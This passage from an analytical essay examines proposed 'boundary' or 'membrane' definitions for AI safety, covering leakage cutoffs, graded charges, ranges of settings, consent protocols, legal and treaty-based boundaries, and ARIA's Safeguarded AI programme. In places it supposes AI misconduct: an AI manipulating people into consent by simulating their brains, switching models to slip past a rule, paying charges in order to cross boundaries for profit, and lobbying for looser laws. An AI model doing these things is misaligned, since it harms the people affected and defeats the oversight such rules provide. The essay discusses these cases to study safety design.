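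Compensation reduces the harm from these mistakes. The court ordered Reynolds to pay the Martins but did not order it to close the plant. The court considered it irrelevant whether the company had been careless, so the Martins could recover even if no better filters existed. Nozick notes that this remedy works badly when polluters each do a little damage to a great many people. If a company does 20 cents of damage to each of 340 million Americans, the total is $68 million, but no one will sue over 20 cents. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public and keep part of the proceeds. Compensating for death is even harder because a payment to the victim's estate does the victim no good, although Nozick observes that people could sell the right to that payment while they were alive.

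Any payment also requires a measure of loss, which bits don't provide. A spoonful of alcohol in a guest's drink and a lethal dose can both leak one bit, but a court would award very different sums for them.

The most important thing an information-theoretic boundary lacks is an account of harm that doesn't depend on the boundary itself. Governments could build notice, appeals and revision around a leakage cutoff, even if awkwardly. But people appealing a decision would need grounds for saying the cutoff gave the wrong answer, and officials would need a way to set the amount of compensation. Both require the separate account of harm that advocates of boundaries hoped to do without.

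However, the account does not need to capture each person's preferences. Nozick's full compensation depends on those preferences, which would be hard for an AI to learn. The judges relied instead on harms that almost anyone would recognise, such as dead animals, lost sleep and land that its owners could no longer farm.

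## Which changes would make the proposals depend less on the setting?

An AI that has only a cutoff has nothing to check it against, whereas judges who suspect that a legal line is in the wrong place can look at the harm done, such as dead cattle. The AI's designers would therefore like a rule whose results change little when its settings change. Several changes to the proposals might help. Designers would still have to choose a setting, but some of the changes would make that choice easier to make well, or at least easier for other people to see.

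### Grading violations

With a hard cutoff, the number of violations is most sensitive to the setting when many people's leakage is close to the cutoff. Suppose a factory leaks 0.050 bit into each of 1,000 neighbours and 0.080 bit into one more. Lowering the cutoff from 0.051 bit to 0.049 bit raises the number of people whose boundaries the factory violates from 1 to 1,001.

The designers could drop the cutoff and charge the AI that runs the factory for every bit. At $100 a bit, 50.08 bits cost $5,008, and raising the price by 1 per cent raises the charge by 1 per cent. A small change in the price can still abruptly change what the AI does. If a filter that halves the leakage costs $2,500, the AI buys it at $100 a bit, when it saves $2,504, but not at $99, when it would save about $2,479. At either price, though, the AI does almost as well with the filter as without it, so a slightly wrong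 price does little damage.

A badly wrong price has a large effect, and the mathematics gives no way to choose the right one. A price also replaces a prohibition with a charge, which an AI would pay for any violation if it expected a large enough profit. This resembles the "cross and compensate" scheme that Sobel found in Nozick, except that the victims need not receive the money.

davidad's 2022 plan already used graded features of the future, which had to stay near zero. His hypothesis, as *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes it, also requires that people could feasibly bring them all the way to 0. Raw leakage can't be one of these features, because even breathing near someone causes some. A workable feature would have to count ordinary leakage as zero, which builds a cutoff into the feature, and someone would still have to decide how near to 0 is near enough.

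His scoring rule for a night-watchman AI, which counts only the lowest mark that any citizen has, depends less on the setting than a total would. If a new setting changes each citizen's mark by at most 0.1, the score also changes by at most 0.1, whereas the sum of eight billion marks could change by 800 million. But the AI's behaviour can change even when the score doesn't. If Ana's mark is −4.0 and Ben's is −3.9, and a slightly different setting swaps them, the score stays at −4.0 but the AI now helps Ben first.

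The marks can also jump if the boundary itself is still all or nothing. In the example of four candidate boundaries, the theft of a phone might give its owner a mark of −2 when the size penalty λ is just below 0.0175, and no mark when λ is just above that value.

davidad has since turned against scores of this kind. In a 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he describes optimising any single measure of the state of the world as "essentially, the root of all evil".

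### Forbidding whatever any setting forbids

Designers who can't agree on a setting could agree on a range and forbid every act that any setting in the range forbids. In the four-region example, suppose the range for λ runs from 0.001 to 1 and the AI follows the entry rule. The largest boundary, at λ = 0.001, forbids everything the smaller ones forbid, so the AI behaves as if λ were 0.001 and leaves the whole household alone.

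The result depends only on the bottom of the range, so people don't need to agree on the top. If the range started at 0.003, the household would lose its protection. If it started at zero, the boundary could expand to include the whole world, and the AI could do nothing.

The method is more useful when a setting can be wrong in either direction. A strict cutoff may merge a husband and wife into one agent, so that nothing he does to her counts as a violation. A lenient cutoff treats them as two agents but allows larger leaks into each. An AI that has to satisfy both cutoffs can't help him poison her or cause the larger leaks that the lenient cutoff allows.

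The bypass rule also benefits from applying every boundary in the range. Wide boundaries let an AI fill a house with gas but narrow ones don't, so an AI bound by all of them could not release the gas, though it also could not serve anyone lunch.

A night-watchman could not work this way. It would have to prevent everything that counts as a violation under even one setting, including one flatmate moving another's mug. The only way to prevent that might be to grab the first flatmate's arm, which would itself be a violation.

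A milder version permits what every setting permits, forbids what every setting forbids, and has the AI ask a person about the rest. How often it asks depends on the range of settings the designers choose. With a range of λ from 0.001 to 1, the AI would have to ask before touching someone's skin, phone or furniture. If the designers narrowed the range to 0.02 to 0.09, every boundary in it would end at the skin and the AI would never ask.

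### Giving many boundaries some weight

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suspected that no single membrane would ever be right, and that a useful theory would take a weighted sum of all possible membranes. Individual people would get most of the weight, and friendships, families and companies would get some. The commenter hoped that a good enough measure of agency would produce these weights, so that nobody would have to set them by hand. Lakin objected that people don't value most possible membranes, and the commenter agreed that the weights could not be equal. The sum would also need to allow for membranes that dissolve without harming anyone, as presumably happens when guests go home from a party.

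The four-region example gives an idea of how this might work. Treat every value of λ in a range as one candidate, and spread the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. Tampering with a phone violates the entry rule whenever λ is below 0.0175. For a range from 0.001 to 1, the share of the weight on such values is

log(0.0175 / 0.001) / log(1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.41

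The table gives the same calculation for each region, for a narrower range, and for weight spread in equal steps instead of equal ratios.

| What the AI tampers with | λ from 0.001 to 1, logarithmic | λ from 0.001 to 0.1, logarithmic | λ from 0.001 to 1, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin | 67% | 100% | 10% |
| Clothes or phone | 41% | 62% | 2% |
| Household | 12% | 18% | 0.1% |

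Weighting removes the sudden jumps. Lowering the top of the range from 1 to 0.9 changes the phone's share only from 41 to 42 per cent. But lowering it to 0.1 raises the share to 62 per cent, so an AI that followed the majority of the weight would tamper with phones under one range and not under the other. Spreading the weight in equal steps almost removes protection for both the phone and the skin.

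No experiment could show which column is right, because 41 per cent is a share of settings and not an estimate of anything. The person and the phone are the same at every setting. Designers would probably try different weightings until individual people ranked highest. In that case they would have chosen the weights to fit their own view of who matters, whatever formula they published.

### Measuring added prediction error

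davidad's definition of piercing, which compares a simplified model of a person with one that lets influence cross the boundary anywhere, avoids some of these choices. If S is the simplified model's prediction error and F is the freer model's, the quantity that matters is

Added error = [S(with the act) − F(with the act)] − [S(without it) − F(without it)]

The subtraction cancels leakage that would happen without the AI. If a person's boundary leaks 0.030 bit a second in everyday life and 0.031 bit a second while the AI is running, only the extra 0.001 bit a second counts against the AI. Designers can therefore detect an intrusion without a nearly perfect blanket, which living things seldom have. The formula also drops the size penalty, but only because someone has already chosen the parts. davidad stresses that these are parts of a causal diagram, not regions of space, so whoever draws the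 diagram decides whether a phone counts as part of its owner or part of the surroundings.

The meaning of "typical" is another setting. In his verdicts on the seven test cases, free food is acceptable if the person has the typical amount of control over whether to accept it, and an advert is acceptable if it works as typical human interactions do. People have a lot of control over whether to accept a dish at a friend's table, but much less over the terms of a software licence, which most accept unread because refusing means losing the service. If an AI offered free groceries on terms like those, people would have a typical amount of control compared with software licences, but not compared with meals at a friend's table.

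The term "operating conditions" contains a third, hidden setting. The normal range for sound, for example, depends on duration as well as loudness. American occupational health guidance allows eight hours at 85 decibels but only 15 minutes at 100. Scientists derived those limits by studying damaged hearing, so the definition's operating conditions rely on the account of harm that the definition was meant to avoid.

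Someone must also choose how to measure error. Suppose an AI bypasses the senses of a group of healthy young people and makes each of them take the first step of the day with the left foot, which the simplified model had given a probability of one half. In another group, the AI secretly kills one person in ten, and the model had given each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying that day. If error is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, the killings add about 1.5 bits per person and the left-foot steps add 1 bit. If error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the killings add 0.01 per person and the steps add 0.25. Statisticians routinely use both measures, but the second makes the killings look trivial, and the first makes them look only about 50% worse than controlling which foot people step with.

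### Asking the person

An AI could ask people where their boundaries lie when they can speak for themselves. davidad's surgeon example shows why it would sometimes have to ask. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he thinks that if anyone could formalise boundary protocols, the procedures for permitting a crossing, they would be strictly better than the boundaries he works with now.

A boundary based on consent can fit an individual in ways that one set by λ cannot. In the four-region example, any λ that protects a person's household also protects their phone. A woman could tell an AI in one sentence that it may read her messages but must stay out of her kitchen, but no size penalty would select that boundary.

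The protocol would still need many rules. If the surgeon finds a second tumour during the operation, the anaesthetised patient can't answer, so the protocol has to specify how far the original permission extends and when it lapses. Critch's test for a harmless crossing is that the person's own decision rule keeps operating and leads them to open up. That test doesn't fit well here, because an anaesthetised person isn't deciding anything. Infants and people in comas can't give permission at all. davidad once hoped that his plan would not need "to load much ethics or aesthetics" (quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*), but the rules for valid consent fill a large part of medical ethics.

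A sufficiently capable AI could also manipulate a person into agreeing. Lakin remarks in the same dialogue that other people are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer doesn't know what is inside them. If an AI could scan and simulate a patient's brain, it could test a thousand ways of asking the question and use one that gets a yes. davidad tentatively answers that the AI should treat humans as players in a cooperative game even when it can predict them as easily as the scripted characters in a video game, though he says he has not thought much about how to do this.

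Consent also fails when an act affects many people at once. If each of 1,000 neighbours has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to some harmless fumes, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 23,000. An AI that shares the air with a city therefore needs a cutoff for how much it may release without asking.

### Borrowing the law's boundaries

Evan Miyazono thinks some boundaries may have several reasonable definitions, which people can choose between only by preference. He mentions property and the sovereignty of towns and communities, which culture, custom and local law already define in very different ways. In his comment on davidad's dialogue, he suggests building AI systems to match the boundaries the law currently protects. Developers could then deploy these systems without having to change the law first, and without having to enforce only the parts of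 it they can derive objectively.

This would replace ε and λ with statutes, which people can read, challenge in court and repeal. It would also settle some questions that no measurement can. Miyazono asks when a fetus gets its own boundary. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, davidad gives a fetus almost no moral weight in the first few weeks, and gradually more until it has a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour replies that most babies would not survive without their parents either, and doubts that better incubators should change the morality, though davidad thinks they do. A statute that names a number of weeks would give an AI a rule to follow despite such disagreements.

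But an AI that crosses borders would need to know whose laws to follow, and the answer could change which lives and belongings it protects. A government that legalised the seizure of a minority's homes would shrink the boundaries the AI respected. Laws also have gaps where AI can do new things. For example, few legislatures have considered how persuasive a machine should be allowed to be. And an AI, or the company that owns it, would gain from lobbying for looser laws.

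Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes using a treaty to draw the lines that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, would enforce. The major powers would negotiate the AI's duties in advance. It would stop invasions, large bioterror attacks and rival superintelligences, and would leave single murders to national police. A panel resembling a court would settle unclear cases, or the AI might simulate the panel's decision. The major powers could amend the rules by consensus. Neyman developed the idea independently of davidad and Eric Drexler, who had discussed something very similar in 2022.

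With a treaty, the parties wouldn't all have to measure the same leakage, but the most powerful of them would write it. Neyman accepts that China might demand an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, and that the others might have to grant it. One commenter pointed out that "initiating violence" is hard to define. It is unclear whether squatting counts, or whether a government initiates violence when it sends police to arrest people in a territory it claims. Another commenter raised a problem similar to Critch's concern with fallbacks in bargaining. Countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort, so a watchman that banned war would have to replace it with another last resort. Existing property rights might fill that role on Earth, but they don't cover the rest of the galaxy, which nobody owns.

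### Separation as a matter of degree

Another approach gives up the sharp line altogether. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns every point in space a degree of separation, normally between 0 and 1, which he calls blanket density:

ρ = 1 − I(inside ; environment | boundary) / I(inside ; environment)

The fraction compares what leaks with everything the inside and the environment share. In the earlier example, where a record usually copies the coin toss in the agent's input channel, the record and the environment share 1 bit and 0.1 bit leaks, so the density is 0.9.

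The formula contains no cutoff, but Possati needs other settings to calculate the density. He draws two circles around each point and treats everything within the smaller one as the inside, the ring between them as the boundary, and the rest as the environment. His simulations use radii of 0.1 and 0.2. A wider ring would often raise the density, much as a thicker band of fluid screened Pearson's chemical spots more thoroughly, so the outer radius plays much the same role as the size penalty. Possati describes the density as relative to an observer and a scale of observation.

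The fraction can also exceed 1. For Pearson's spots, with the flow across the edge as the boundary, it would be 1.73 and the density would be −0.73. Possati's algorithm replaces any density below 0.001 with 0.001. This keeps the numbers usable, but it gives a description that is worse than none the same density as one that is only useless.

A ratio can mislead when the goal is to protect people. If a person and their surroundings share 1,000 bits and the density is 0.99, 10 bits leak. If another person and their surroundings share 0.02 bit and the density is 0.5, 0.01 bit leaks. The first person is better separated by Possati's measure but has a thousand times as much leakage.

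Possati asks where an agent can learn about its surroundings and does not propose a safety rule. In his model, learning slows as the density rises and stops when it reaches 1. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the boundary proposals, which treat a density of 1 as the ideal. If the record in the coin example always copied the input channel, nothing would leak and the density would be 1, yet the agent would learn the first toss perfectly. An AI that used the density to decide whether to act would still need a cutoff or a penalty.

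### Getting two models to agree

The choice of model would matter less if different models agreed on which acts were violations. In April 2024, mathematicians and other researchers met in Berkeley for the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop. In an update that week, Lakin wrote that the workshop aimed to develop the mathematics of boundaries, ultimately for use in real situations. Lakin also reported a $40,000 grant from the blogger Scott Alexander for work on the subject.

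Miyazono, one of the organisers, later said he hoped such work would let people specify a boundary violation in one scientific model and confidently identify the same violation in another. A toxicologist might describe a poisoning in milligrams per litre of blood, while a model of behaviour might show only that someone has stopped answering the phone. A reliable translation between models would keep an AI from escaping a rule by switching models. Without one, an AI could do this with the doctor's hammer, which infiltrates the patient in a coarse model of the knee-jerk reflex but not in a detailed one. But the translation would not determine what dose counts as a poisoning, so if the toxicologist set the cutoff too high, the error would carry over to every other model.

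Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, an account by one of the participants, describes a small group that went back over a talk and listed its key words and symbols. Each member had been translating the talk into a different kind of mathematics. They had come to discuss what "boundary violation" meant and found that they had not agreed on the more basic terms "system" and "dynamics". The account recommends that organisers of a future workshop fix such meanings beforehand, and offers definitions in which every system has an interface through which it can interact with others.

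Miyazono also passed on a suggestion to separate the physical edge of an agent's body from the range of conditions in which the agent stays well, both of which researchers had been calling boundaries. davidad's operating conditions are a boundary of the second kind, so specifying them requires some idea of what it means for the agent to be well. Miyazono thought that work on translating between models might lead far from Critch's division of the world into four parts.

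### Where the work stands in 2026

Few researchers have worked on these repairs. *Boundaries / Membranes*, an index that Lakin (2023) created on LessWrong, lists about fifty posts, most of them from 2022 to 2024. The most recent, from December 2025, is on Zarncke's method for discovering agents.

davidad's programme at ARIA has moved away from the subject. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He therefore cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI, since he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the same abilities soon. Ammann reports that £18 million went instead towards tools for modelling systems and proving that they behave as specified. Her thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity the first application and gives the end of 2027 as the programme's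 closing date. It does not discuss the boundaries of people or other agents.

Her example of a safety specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with a world in which the AI does not act. This keeps davidad's baseline but replaces leakage with harm. Someone still has to name the harm and set the limit. Even a limit of one death per million people a year would allow 8,000 deaths a year worldwide. The programme in effect treats the setting as a political choice and looks for a fair way to make it. Ammann wants the people affected to take part, and the programme invited research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could deliberate and how bargaining formulas could combine their views.

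Since giving up the directorship in 2026, davidad has changed his approach too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he says his 2022 plan assumed that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, which he no longer thinks is possible. He now expects many AI systems to be good in their own right, and wants them to use formal proofs to establish trust and form a coalition against the ones that aren't. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. By July he put the chance of doom below 5 per cent.

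An AI with sound enough moral judgement would not need ε or λ, because it could consider each case on its merits. But nobody outside the AI could then check its conduct against a published standard. davidad bases his confidence largely on long conversations with the models, and concedes that he can't share this evidence with others. Even his optimistic view doesn't settle how to count agents. In the dialogue with Vals, he predicts that independent minds will converge on a principle of non-coercion, but probably not on "one human, one vote", because individuals are hard to identify in general.

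In the other dialogue, Alfour denies that either humans or language models have discovered a general concept of the good. He observes that the models give contradictory answers to moral questions, depending heavily on the prompt. If he is right, whoever writes the prompt also chooses a setting.
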